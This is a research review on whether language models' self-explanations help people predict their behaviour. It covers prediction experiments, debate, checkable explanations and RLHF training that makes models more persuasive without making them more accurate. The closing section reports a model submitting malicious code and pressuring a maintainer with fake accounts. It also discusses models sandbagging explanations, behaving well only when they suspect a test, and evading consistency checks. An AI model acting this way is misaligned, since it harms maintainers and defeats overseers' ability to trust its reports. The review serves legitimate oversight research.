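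Explanations helped partly by correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, the predictors often predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. Some predictors may have been wrong beforehand too, so the explanations didn't necessarily cause every error. In one example, though, the explanation did imply the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve,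 killing the men again, although its stated principle implied going straight. On moral dilemmas like this one, explanations removed only 6% of prediction errors on average, compared with 43% for diabetes diagnoses, and for some models they made predictions worse.

#### Studies with less encouraging results

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The explanations raised a weaker judge model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These gains may be inflated, because judges could decline to predict and this seems to have counted as an error. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy on one set of questions was only 40.5%, which is worse than guessing. The explanations may therefore have helped partly by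 making the judges more willing to guess.

The type of explanation can matter a great deal. In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had three small models answer questions about short passages, and a judge model predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards raised it by 3 to 4. But the reasoning sometimes nearly gave away the answer to the next question. In the paper's example of a successful prediction, the model had already written that the passage doesn't mention the office the next question was about. Much of the benefit remained when the judge predicted a different model's answers, as in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. For Qwen 3 models, however, Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations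 were more useful than raw reasoning. That reasoning was about five times as long, so the relevant parts may have been harder to find.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) studied surprising behaviour in realistic conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It said randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently misled it.

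An investigating model found thousands of surprising behaviours, edited the prompts and measured what changed. Karvonen and colleagues then asked two Qwen models to explain their own surprising behaviour, and had five predictors judge whether particular edits would change it. Before training, the models' explanations didn't help the predictors. After the models were trained on the results of earlier investigations, their explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models confidently named specific causes and were often wrong. Strong predictors could already do well from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation could reduce their accuracy more.

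#### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. A patient's profile has a few listed features, and a model can list the ones it gave the most weight, but in a long conversation almost any word could have caused the behaviour. The choice of models can't be the only cause, because both studies used Qwen3-8B. Its explanations removed 29% of errors in the study by Mayne and colleagues, but gave no benefit in the other study until the researchers trained the model.

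The researchers' choice of cases probably matters too. If most of an explanation's value lies in reasons that any sensible model would give, it should help when the model behaves sensibly. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for surprising behaviour. Few people would guess that a model misreads a program because an input is called "max", and the model is likely to offer a more conventional reason. This is a problem for supervisors, who need explanations most when a model does something they didn't expect.

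Hong and Roth's January study found that the measured benefit of explanations also depends on how researchers change the questions. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped less when the changed question differed more from the original. Evaluators should therefore use changes that resemble the cases the model will be used on. A high score on patients who differ from the original patient in two features doesn't show that the model's explanations will be useful for a new disease.

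### When explanations persuade people of wrong answers

A person who can't check an answer may accept it because the model argues for it well. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can get worse with ordinary training by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs to solve set problems, and people had only a few minutes to check each answer. Training made the models better at convincing the checkers but not at answering correctly. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs.

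A rise of this size makes approval much less informative. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a checker approves 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 69% of the approved answers are right. If the checker starts approving 64% of the wrong answers, the share that are right falls to 58%, though the model is no less accurate.

In Hong and Roth's January study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be luck and doesn't justify such a large rise in confidence. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the same question twice, since no group did so without an explanation.

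The volunteers' written comments show how this can happen. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead people to a wrong prediction when it doesn't determine the model's next answer. A judge model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time on the same questions, so the much larger gains for judge models are poor evidence of how much explanations help people.

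Hong and Roth's later study suggests that fluent wording adds little information. Hong and Roth used a program to find the sentence in a passage that most influenced a model's answer. Quoting that sentence in a fixed template raised the judge's accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When another model rewrote the program's findings in more natural prose, the gain was only about 2 points.

### Debate and checkable explanations

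One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so the judge can find the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments. Judge models were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. However, the judges lacked only the text, and a verified quotation could supply the part they needed. A supervisor of a superhuman model may have all the information and still be unable to follow the argument.

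Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year. Debate did better than having a single model argue for an answer that might be right or wrong. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate also did better than letting the judge answer directly, but on other tasks the results were mixed. This evidence is old, and it is weakest for the situation that matters most here, where people cannot check a model's answers.

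Developers can also train models to write explanations that are easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried this in 2024 with school maths problems. They rewarded a model in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that a smaller model accepted, and in a "deceptive" role for wrong solutions that fooled the smaller model. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions but less accurate at checking the deceptive ones.

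Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give explanations that can be checked in a different way, by changing the prompt. For each suggested cause, the explanation includes a change to the prompt and an estimate of how much that change would affect the model's behaviour. The researchers tested whether this training carried over to a simpler setting, in which the prompt contains a hint, such as the user's opinion or a professor's supposed answer. The model should report that the hint influenced its answer only if removing the hint would have changed the answer. Training raised the larger model's accuracy from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outside observer.

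The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, didn't improve. Before training, it almost never mentioned the hint. After training, when the hint was the user's opinion, it reported being influenced in 84% of the cases where the opinion had influenced it and 82% of the cases where it had not. A supervisor who looked only at the 84% figure would think the training had worked very well.

Results with planted hints can also be a poor predictor of results on other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 points with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

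In the experiment, the predictors misled by the trained explanations couldn't test them by changing the prompt and running the model again, but a supervisor often can. If a model attributes its answer to the input names "max" and "min", anyone with access to the model can rename the inputs and rerun it. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2. A specific explanation that is often wrong may therefore still be useful as a list of things to test. But these experiments reveal only what caused an answer, so a supervisor still won't know whether a forecast for 2035 is right.

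### Strategic explanations

The argument so far relies on the assumption that models explain as well as they can and behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. A strategic model, which chooses its answers partly for their effect on its examiners, might do neither.

A model could explain a rule perfectly and have no intention of following it. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute later replayed the scenario and asked the model separately about the attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. The model may have been acting strategically, or it may have failed to use what it knew, as GPT-4o did with the snake in the toolbox. In either case, a long-explanation test on the ethics of hacking would have given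 a misleading impression of how the model would behave.

A model could also explain badly on purpose, perhaps to hide a dangerous ability. This would weaken one of the test's more reliable inferences, from a bad explanation to a lack of understanding. In the earlier calculation for models, a bad explanation lowered the estimate of understanding from 50% to 6%. If models that understand deliberately gave bad explanations in a tenth of the cases where they would otherwise have given good ones, a bad explanation would lower the estimate only to 28%. The same caution applies when a student does poorly and its teacher may have misled it.

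A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. But if it does change its behaviour, the evaluator could find that its explanations predict its answers very well during the test, and still learn little about what it will do in real use. Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown how their results relate to cases where a model has a reason to misreport its reasoning.

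A strategic model can also get around a consistency check if it sees a question and its opposite in one conversation, because it can make the two answers consistent. The supervisor should ask the questions in separate conversations, preferably as part of what looks like ordinary work. This makes deception harder because the model has to keep its false answers consistent without knowing which ones the supervisor will compare. A model with a simple enough rule for lying could still do this.

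The supervisor can also look beyond what the model writes, for evidence in its internal activity. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic is putting more work into monitoring this activity, including by translating it into text, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describes one such translation method. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

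Karvonen and colleagues tested this method and two other tools for reading internal activity, and none of them helped a predictor judge which edits would change a model's behaviour. The translations usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but a judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. A supervisor who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer should probably still start by editing the prompt and running the model again, if they can.
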